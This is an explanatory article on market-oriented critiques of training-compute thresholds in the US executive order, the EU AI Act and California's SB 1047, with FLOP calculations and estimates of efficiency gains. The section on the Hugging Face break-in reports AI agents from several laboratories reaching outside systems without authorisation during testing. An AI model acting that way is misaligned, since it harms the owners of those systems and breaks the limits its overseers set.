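# Libertarian critiques of training-compute thresholds in AI regulation

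## What is a training-compute threshold, and who objects to it?

A training-compute threshold is a rule that attaches legal duties to an AI model, or to the company that builds it, once the computation used to train the model passes a fixed amount. In 2023 and 2024, such thresholds appeared in a United States executive order, the European Union's AI Act and a California bill. A group of market-oriented American writers, chiefly Dean Ball and Adam Thierer, objected that the numbers were arbitrary and would quickly go out of date, and that the law should address the harm a technology does instead of how people make it. Thierer objects to any regulation of AI's inputs, while Ball came to accept that the companies building the most capable systems might need some regulation but disputed what should trigger it.

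### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and performs many multiplications and additions for each token. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations performed during training.

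Nobody needs to count them one by one. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on choosing multilingual training data, uses the standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six counts the operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes roughly four more.

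Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a convenient example, because the company published both inputs. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gave it 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reported the same total. It is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 but less than two-fifths of the American threshold of 10^26.

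Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, and for these models N should count only the active parameters. Trinity Large, a model in the *UberWeb* comparison, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any given token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its compute comes to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the threshold. The estimate for Llama 3 covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train a model further to follow instructions and use tools, and under a law based on cumulative compute, that training counts too.

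A more common mistake is to confuse total operations with operations per second. Engineers rate chips and data centres by speed, usually abbreviated FLOPS, which differs from FLOPs, the plural of FLOP, only by a capital letter. A training threshold is a running total, like the distance on a car's odometer. Biden's executive order set thresholds of both kinds, 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. Someone who misread the first as a speed would imagine a machine a million times faster than the cluster threshold. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of a machine's theoretical maximum speed.

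### The three laws

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (United States, 2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Act (European Union, 2024) | 10^25 operations | A presumption of systemic risk, which brings testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
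| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute cost | Safety plans, shutdown capability and audits, backed by liability | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. The order covered many subjects, including competition, workers' rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Its compute thresholds were part of the reporting requirements for companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models partly by size, at least tens of billions of parameters, and partly by capabilities, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons or finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale. It required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for deciding which models had to be reported, and to keep those conditions up to date.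 Until the Secretary did so, the requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23.

These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how those weights were protected, and how the model had performed in red-team tests (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour). They did not need a licence, and the reporting section set no safety standard for models. Under another clause, American cloud companies were to report when a foreign person rented their machines for a training run that met the 10^26 threshold on a large enough cluster.

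In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting duty quarterly. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold and covered developers' plans for the following six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Four months later, on the day he took office, President Trump revoked Biden's order in *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which listed several dozen rescissions.

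The European threshold is ten times lower and has a different legal effect. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 allows a provider to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

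Under *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of models with this classification must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect both the model and the hardware it runs on, and evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

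Europe has a second, lower threshold that readers sometimes confuse with the first. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The site's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that a model with about one billion parameters would typically reach this threshold if its developer trained it on enough data. By the formula above, that would take some 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for a model four hundred times the size. Developers of models in this wider class must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, but are exempt from the heavier duties. The threshold's similarity to the American figure for biological models is a coincidence.

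SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, set the most demanding requirements for developers. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that its compute figure mirrored the one in Biden's order. The firm also contrasted the bill with Colorado's, which regulates AI by business sector or application. This is the difference between model-based regulation, which applies to models with a certain property, and use-based regulation, which depends on where a model is used.

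Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a model was "covered" only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million, at average cloud prices when training began. A company that further trained another developer's covered model came under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million on them. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute figures every year. The dollar figure would have risen with inflation, but the agency could not have changed it. In response to complaints that the bill would burden too many developers, an analysis for a California State Assembly committee stressed that only the legislature could do so.

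The two conditions, 10^26 operations and a cost of a hundred million dollars, matched only at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. Once cloud computing became cheaper than that, a developer could pass 10^26 and remain outside the law because the run had not cost enough. Falling prices would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold, whatever the agency did. This would have protected small companies worried about being covered by accident. But a dangerous model does not become safer when its training gets cheaper, so the result is odd for anyone who thinks danger depends on what a model can do.

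Before training started, developers of covered models would have had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. The attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put public safety in imminent danger, the civil penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the model's compute cost the first time and 30 per cent after that.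 For a model just over the threshold, those penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

The legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) in August 2024. The governor vetoed it, and the veto reached the Senate on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill.

The threshold has a different legal effect in each text, which affects the critics' case. California's SB 1047 would have exempted any model below the threshold from its safety duties, however capable the model was. The executive order also exempted models below its threshold, but that threshold was provisional, and models above it faced only reporting requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, crossing the threshold shifts the burden of argument, but officials can still exempt a model above it or cover one below it. The complaint that a compute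 threshold lets small but dangerous models through is therefore strongest against SB 1047 and weaker against the AI Act, although market-oriented critics may object to the discretion the Act gives officials.

### Why drafters chose compute

These laws all use compute as an easily measured proxy for what they are meant to regulate. European Parliament Research describes the AI Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", and the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the 10^25 line is meant to capture the most advanced models of the day.

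A compute threshold lets developers work out in advance whether a law will apply, because they choose the model's size and the amount of data before training begins. It can also be used in a rule like California's that imposed duties before training, whereas a test of capabilities has to wait until there is a model to test.

Models trained with more compute are also more capable, at least when other things stay the same. Meta trained Llama 3 in three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens each, so the largest used roughly fifty times the compute of the smallest. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9 per cent, the 70-billion model 68.0 and the 405-billion model 73.8. The Llama Team had expected the flagship to beat smaller models "trained using the same procedure". But training procedures differ between companies and improve over time, and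 critics press this point hardest.

### The critics

Dean Ball worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. He left that August for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. Adam Thierer is at the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank in Washington, and previously worked at Mercatus and the Cato Institute. He is best known for "permissionless innovation", the idea that the law should allow new technology by default and restrict it only in response to demonstrated harm. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies. Jennifer Huddleston works on technology policy at Cato, and Will Rinehart does the same at the American Enterprise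 Institute (AEI), which is conservative and pro-business.

"Libertarian" is a loose label for this group. It fits Huddleston, whose institute is openly libertarian, and Thierer's default rule against prior restraint. It fits Ball rather poorly, since he has made federal AI policy from inside government and accepts that some regulation of frontier developers, the makers of the most capable models of their time, may be justified. All of them are suspicious, to varying degrees, of rules that bind before anyone has shown harm.

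Criticism of compute thresholds also comes from outside market-oriented circles. When Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, he complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. In Europe, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but that the Commission had not committed itself. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to the same report. An undated Commission page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, lists the threshold as "currently under review".

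## Why do these writers object to regulating how AI is trained?

Adam Thierer objects to any rule based on how much computation went into a model. He thinks laws should be based on what AI systems do. The European Commission can meet complaints about an outdated threshold by raising it, but no new threshold would satisfy Thierer.

### Thierer's argument

Thierer starts from permissionless innovation, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a new technology. He makes an exception for a "concrete, near-term threat", according to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. The opposite rule, the precautionary principle, requires developers to show that a technology is safe before releasing it. Thierer worries that the harm done by precaution is hard to see. The victims of a harmful product can complain, but nobody can name the people an abandoned product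 would have helped. In a 2023 post collected in the Technology Liberation Front's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*, he warned that many important applications would never get "off the drawing board".

Thierer's main evidence is the history of the internet. He told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that Congress and the Clinton administration had made freedom to innovate the default for digital business in the 1990s, while Europe chose heavier regulation. By his count, 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American, and he found it difficult to name a European one. Regulation may explain only part of that gap. Jennifer Huddleston of Cato, who made the same comparison at the hearing, acknowledged "many other factors".

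In *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, a June 2023 essay for the R Street Institute, Thierer urged regulators to focus on "system outcomes instead of system inputs or design". Inputs are the data, models and computing systems that go into a product. He argued that regulators who inspect them have to guess at harms that have not happened, and that every inspection gives somebody a chance to delay or veto the product. Developers are then, in his words, "guilty until proven innocent". He proposed outcome-based regulation instead, which applies the law to harmful acts and results, whatever technology people used. In February 2024 he included this among ten principles for a new congressional task force, and complained of scenarios "pulled straight from the dystopian plots of science fiction".

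Waiting for harm is tolerable only if someone can act when it occurs, so the argument depends on existing laws. Thierer's essay lists many. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI. In February 2023, the federal road-safety regulator made Tesla recall its self-driving system and update the software in more than 300,000 vehicles. Other agencies police deceptive claims and hiring discrimination, and people can sue for negligence or defective design. Thierer accepts that Congress might later have to fill gaps in these laws.

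Thierer's list of agencies supports his case less than it appears to, because it includes the Food and Drug Administration, which approves devices before they go on sale. Permissionless innovation opposes that kind of requirement, and in the same month Thierer and Neil Chilson published an essay against an "FDA for Algorithms". The two positions are compatible if pre-approval suits a device with a known medical purpose but not a general-purpose model. That still leaves a gap in oversight, because none of the agencies he named was responsible for supervising a laboratory while it tested a general-purpose model that nobody had yet bought.

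The essay, the ten principles and the March testimony do not discuss the 10^26 threshold. The essay predates Biden's order and opposes licensing, a new AI agency and demands that developers explain how every part of a system works. A compute threshold differs from these because regulators can use an input to decide which companies to question, then ask about outputs. Biden's order did this when it required companies above the threshold to hand over the results of red-team tests, which show what a model does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law article, defends thresholds on similar grounds, as one of the best available ways to identify models that may need "further scrutiny". Thierer's principle is therefore a stronger objection to SB 1047, which would have imposed duties before training began, than to Biden's order.

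He also had a larger fear about government power over computers. In a Technology Liberation Front post (2023) that September, he wrote that policy might become "an all-out war on computation", in which governments responded to a hypothetical danger from AI by creating a real one, authoritarian control of computing and science. In June, introducing a study of existential risk on the same blog, he had called bans and pauses "largely futile" because many countries would not agree to them. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported his point that stopping unlicensed developers from training frontier models would take "Orwellian" surveillance. The surveillance argument is good against a licence or a worldwide cap, since somebody would have to find the secret training runs, but weak against a duty to report, which a few well-known companies can satisfy with paperwork.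 The order's clause on foreign customers of American cloud companies is an intermediate case, because it asked private firms to watch for large training runs on the government's behalf.

### The March 2024 hearing

On 21 March 2024 Thierer, Huddleston and Chilson argued against Biden's order before a House subcommittee. The transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) shows that they spent more time on the President's legal authority than on the threshold. Biden had based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry to produce what is needed for national defence.

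In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) gave three reasons why the Defense Production Act did not authorise the order's reporting rule. First, the Act exists to increase production, but he said the order produced only "reams of filings to the Federal Government". Officials normally use the Act's information-gathering section to find weaknesses in industrial capacity that public money can then fix. Second, the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Congress was considering 78 AI bills at the time. Third, the Act is an emergency power, and he saw no emergency in a field that had been developing for decades and that the United States already led. Huddleston (2024) warned supporters of the policy that presidents rarely give such powers back and that a later president might use them for other ends.

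Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress had failed to legislate. It had passed 31 laws since January 2023, he said, and half of them named post offices. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, also blamed the use of the Act on the lack of legislation, and argued that clearer expectations would help companies innovate. Congress's inaction explains why Biden acted, but it does not show that the Act allowed him to. The critics' legal objection is to who made the rule, so Congress could have met it by enacting the same threshold. Huddleston accepted that Congress might adopt something similar.

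The threshold did come up in one exchange, when William Timmons, a Republican, asked whether the reporting requirements would chill innovation. Chilson answered that companies might choose to "limit ourselves artificially" and stay below the cap to avoid handing over sensitive data. That choice depends on how the burden of reporting compares with the value of a bigger model, and a report costs little compared with a training run of something like $100 million. Companies have more reason to hold back in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower and the duties are heavier, yet Bertuzzi reported in 2026 that tens of models would soon pass it. Some smaller developers may have held back, but the industry as a whole plainly did not.

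Thierer added that the order did not apply in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so any burden would fall only on American companies. He was still making this kind of argument in 2025, when he told another House subcommittee that European and state-level rules were both putting pressure on American developers.

### A contested danger

In *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, Will Rinehart of AEI (2024) wrote that the bill's whole framework assumed advanced models would pose a threat, which was "highly contested", and that it required safety measures on which experts did not agree. He added that if the models were so dangerous, the federal government should regulate them. In an earlier article for AEI, he had called the bill "an extensive safety compliance regime", but staff of a California State Assembly committee thought its requirements were "not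 onerous".

Rinehart borrowed a calculation from a commenter on the blog *Astral Codex Ten* that shows how much depends on the assumption. SB 1047 asked developers to take "reasonable care". American lawyers often explain reasonableness with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a person must take a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. The commenter set L at $100 trillion, as the value of the world economy, and P at 10 per cent, which makes any precaution costing less than $10 trillion compulsory.

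The example exaggerates, because few precautions would remove the whole risk. One that removed a thousandth of it would justify spending up to $10 billion. But a developer who put the probability of disaster at one in a billion would have to spend no more than $100,000, even on a precaution that removed all the risk. Companies and courts would have had to choose between such figures with very little evidence, which makes Rinehart's complaint a serious one.

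Waiting for better evidence is also risky. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock cite Thierer as a libertarian advocate of leaving AI to the market, and point out that experts often recognise exponential growth too late. In early 2020 some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. For over a decade the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year. These two examples don't show that AI's dangers will grow in the same way, but they make the lack of past harm less reassuring.

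### Hammond's reply, and Ball's

The best reply to the critics came from Samuel Hammond, who shares much of their outlook. Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that Dean Ball later joined, published 95 theses on AI in May 2024. He wanted deregulation across most of the economy but supported the 10^26 reporting rule as a temporary measure. He argued that regulating by "use" or "risk" often covers far more than a compute threshold does, even though it sounds friendlier to markets. A high threshold applies to a few laboratories, while a use-based law has to cover every school, insurer and hospital that might use AI in one of the listed ways.

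Chilson's testimony supports Hammond here. Chilson complained that other parts of Biden's order relied on a definition of AI so broad that it probably covered financial software from the 1980s, and that one provision could affect every employer in the country. The compute threshold was among the order's narrowest provisions.

Ball replied in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that Hammond had overlooked an option. Besides regulating models or uses, a government can regulate conduct, which is Ball's name for the outcome-based approach. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, and legislators can amend existing law where AI opens a gap. Ball had held this view since at least September 2023, when he largely finished the essay he introduces in another Hyperdimensional post, *A Classical Liberal Framework for AI Regulation*.

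Ball took his example from that day's news: OpenAI had demonstrated a model that could guess a user's emotional state from a phone's camera. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so a general-purpose assistant with this ability might become unlawful when someone took it into a classroom. People can lawfully read each other's faces, and Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid software from doing the same.

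In the comments on Hyperdimensional, Hammond replied that Ball had just illustrated his point about use-based rules. He wrote that conduct-based law might be better, but that it had little to do with using compute to "pick out frontier labs for oversight". Hammond was right about this, because a government might learn from a handful of laboratories' reports what a new model can do before somebody misuses it, but it can't learn this from laws against fraud and theft.

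Ball called the order's reporting requirements "basically fine" and was glad that a later president could easily cancel them. But he thought the 10^26 threshold was "just a made up number" that should rise over time, and he had already made a technical case against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*.

Ball feared pre-approval. If an agency had to approve every model above the threshold, as nuclear regulators approve reactors, it might turn into "a central planning agency", and model-based regulation would end up as use-based regulation. His reasoning seems to be that nobody can approve a general-purpose model without deciding which of its uses are acceptable. Hammond said he also opposed pre-approval and wanted only oversight under defence and national-security powers. Ball said this oversight "sounds scary" and preferred an informal channel through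 which companies could alert the government to problems during training. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for rules on large developers instead of on models or uses.

The two men agreed about the reporting rule but disagreed about where government oversight would lead. Events in June 2026 supported part of Ball's fear. The Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide, and officials then pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted (Fortune, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the new system "de facto involuntary licensing" and objected that nobody knew the requirements.

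Yet this system did not develop from a compute threshold. Biden's threshold had been gone for more than a year, and the government said its concern about Anthropic's models was cybersecurity. Officials relied on a national-security power, the kind of authority Hammond had favoured and Ball had found scary. Brad Smith of Microsoft complained to Fortune of "regulation without transparent or complete rules". With a published number, however arbitrary, companies would at least have known whether the rules covered them.

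### The break-in at Hugging Face

By the summer of 2026, the dangers of frontier models were much harder to dismiss as science fiction. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates a marked shift in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July.

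The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI admitted its agents had also entered a non-public Australian government portal, that Anthropic disclosed four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and that Google revealed its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. None of this amounts to the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and Rinehart's premise remains contested at that scale. But these incidents are the kind of concrete, near-term threat for which Thierer makes an exception.

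California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. An advocate of outcome-based regulation can fairly cite the suit as evidence that this approach works. The victim and the developer are known, and a court can judge whether the precautions were reasonable by examining a real event instead of guessing at the odds of catastrophe. The prospect of similar suits also gives other laboratories a reason to take more care. None of this requires measuring training compute. A rule that only required more testing might not have helped either, since the break-in happened during a test.

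The suit also came four months after the break-in, and any judgment will come later still. The victim can bear that delay if it can repair its systems. The delay would be far worse if the damage were irreversible or more than the developer could pay for, because a lawsuit would not compensate the victims enough and the threat of one would not deter the developer enough.

*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a post on the market-oriented law and economics blog Truth on the Market, assumes that AI is risky and treats "where the risk attaches" as the harder question. In the Hugging Face incident, the risk arose during the developer's own testing, before any customer was involved, so a use-based law about hiring or lending would not have covered it. Liability does cover it, but only if somebody finds out. Much of what outsiders know about the other incidents comes from the companies' own disclosures,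 and a court cannot judge an outcome that nobody has reported. An outcome-based system for frontier AI therefore needs laboratories to report their accidents, and legislators would still have to decide which laboratories must report.

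## Is 10^26 arbitrary, and does such a number go out of date?

A training-compute threshold is one way to decide which laboratories must report. In his April 2024 Hyperdimensional post, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball argued that it was a poor basis for anything beyond that, because any fixed number would soon cover the wrong models. Enough new models have appeared since then to test his prediction.

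### Ball's dilemma

Ball started from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how governments simplify what they govern so that officials can keep track of it. After the French Revolution, for example, the new rulers imposed standard measures, including the kilogram, in place of many local ones. Ball wrote that when generative AI surprised Washington in 2022, policymakers also needed a simple measure and quickly settled on training compute.

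He objected to compute as a measure because it is a cost, though he did not object to simplification itself. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, puts heavier duties on larger banks. Some banks may stay small to avoid them, but companies generally want to grow, so size remains a workable measure. Compute is different because no company wants to use more than it needs. A developer that can build the same model with half the operations will do so anyway, and a threshold gives it another reason to.

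Ball cited better training methods and a technique from the Japanese company Sakana AI for merging existing models with very little new computation. His most striking example was a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model one-eighteenth the size needs just as much compute if it is trained on eighteen times as much text.

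He concluded that governments faced a dilemma. If they kept raising the threshold to match the frontier, it would cover only the largest firms, which he thought already took safety seriously. Smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute and escape the rules. If governments left the threshold at about 10^26, cheaper chips would bring much of the industry under oversight, although advanced AI had not yet done any obvious harm.

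Part of this argument has held up poorly. Companies do use compute more efficiently, but they have mostly used the gains to build more capable models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It is also harder to trust the largest firms to look after safety unsupervised now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. By 2025 Ball himself wanted any rules to cover only the largest developers, though with annual spending as the trigger.

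### What the number stands for

In July 2025, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, pointed out that no finding in machine-learning research links 10^26 operations to a particular risk of catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 had never claimed that one did. They wanted a rough line that would capture the generation after GPT-4, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold covered GPT-4 and its rivals, while the American one started at about five times GPT-4's compute. Both thresholds were based on the models on the market in 2023 rather than on a level of danger.

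Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led Cohere's research lab, had made a similar complaint from outside the market-oriented group. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she found that none of the policies justified choosing these numbers over larger or smaller ones. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, get worse as models grow, but they appear far below 10^25. She also argued that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

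Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that laws often use proxies, but they thought training compute was becoming a worse one. In September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, and Epoch AI thinks it probably also falls below the European threshold.

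Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. A tenfold saving is equal to the gap between the European and American thresholds. It also helps explain why OpenAI could probably train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still make it better at many useful tasks.

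Models like o1 also perform better when they use more inference compute to think for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that no existing threshold attaches any duty to inference. It suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer and tries many answers. The hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured. Users would have to pay for the extra computation each time they used the capability, but a regulator who looked only at training would miss that computation entirely.

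What counts as training has also become harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether a developer should include the computation used to write synthetic data (training text that another model produces). They also asked about runs that crash and restart from a saved copy, experimental techniques that fail, and future models that keep learning after release. Different states might answer differently, so a model could fall under the law in one state but not in another.

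Some of these questions matter much more than others. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that training after the pre-training stage took 10 to 20 per cent of a model's total compute. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it makes up a 20 per cent difference in less than two months. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* implies that counting experiments could more than double the total. Synthetic data can make a larger difference still. DistilBERT, an early model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Including BERT's own training would multiply DistilBERT's total more than thirtyfold. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, but that is not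 the same as counting the training of the model that generated it.

### How fast a fixed number ages

Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability halves every *h* months. The time it takes to fall tenfold is

t = h × log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 × h

If the halving time is 16 months, a tenfold fall takes about 53 months, or nearly four and a half years. If it is 8 months, the fall takes about 27 months, slightly longer than the two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

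Several well-known estimates are close to the faster rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that give halving times of six to eight months. The full range is much wider:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at 1.6 times a year. He holds data and model size fixed, so his figure leaves out the benefit of better training data.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper chips. Running a model efficiently is not quite the same as training it efficiently.
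- Anson Ho of Epoch AI offers a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, including reinforcement learning, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each score on an index of benchmarks.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall |
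|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 18 months | 59 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 2 months | 7 months |

MIRI's figure deserves the least weight. Ho warns that trend lines like this often rest on a few models and have sometimes given absurd results, such as a rate of 30,000 times a year. But even at the slowest estimated rate, a threshold meant to mark a fixed capability would be off by a factor of ten within five years.

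Small developers may benefit less from this progress than Ball expected. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains it estimates to two changes: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute in larger training runs. A start-up with a small budget would therefore gain less than a frontier laboratory, and progress might slow if training runs stopped growing. The evidence is thin because the experiments were tiny and the paper extrapolates from them to runs at least a hundred thousand times larger.

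### Missing capable models and catching ordinary ones

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute or catch an ordinary model trained with a lot. Which mistake is more common depends on what legislators want the threshold to track.

Suppose legislators care about a fixed level of danger that takes 10^27 operations to reach today, and set the threshold at 10^26 as a precaution. At first, their only mistake is to include harmless models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations. With a halving time of 8 months, the compute needed for the dangerous capability falls to 10^26 after 27 months. Developers can then build dangerous models below the threshold, so legislators should lower it. If legislators instead want to monitor the most advanced models, whatever those can do, the threshold becomes too low as training compute grows. With fivefold annual growth,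 a threshold set at the frontier is only a tenth of the frontier after about 17 months. It covers more and more ordinary models, so legislators should raise it.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the clearest case of a capable model below the threshold. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

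DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. It was also less than a tenth of the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which V3 beat on most of the tests DeepSeek published. A month after releasing V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1.

In early 2026 the leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* gives it 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute. That is below 10^25, though later training and synthetic data might push the total counted under European rules above it.

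A capable model is not necessarily a dangerous one, and nobody has tied a catastrophe to DeepSeek-V3. But the gap in dangerous skills is narrow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, trailed the closed models by six to seven months. This supports Ball's prediction that smaller developers would catch up quickly. It also gives governments a reason to watch the largest firms even if the rules never cover the smaller ones, because tests of the leading models would show officials what cheaper models might do about six months later.

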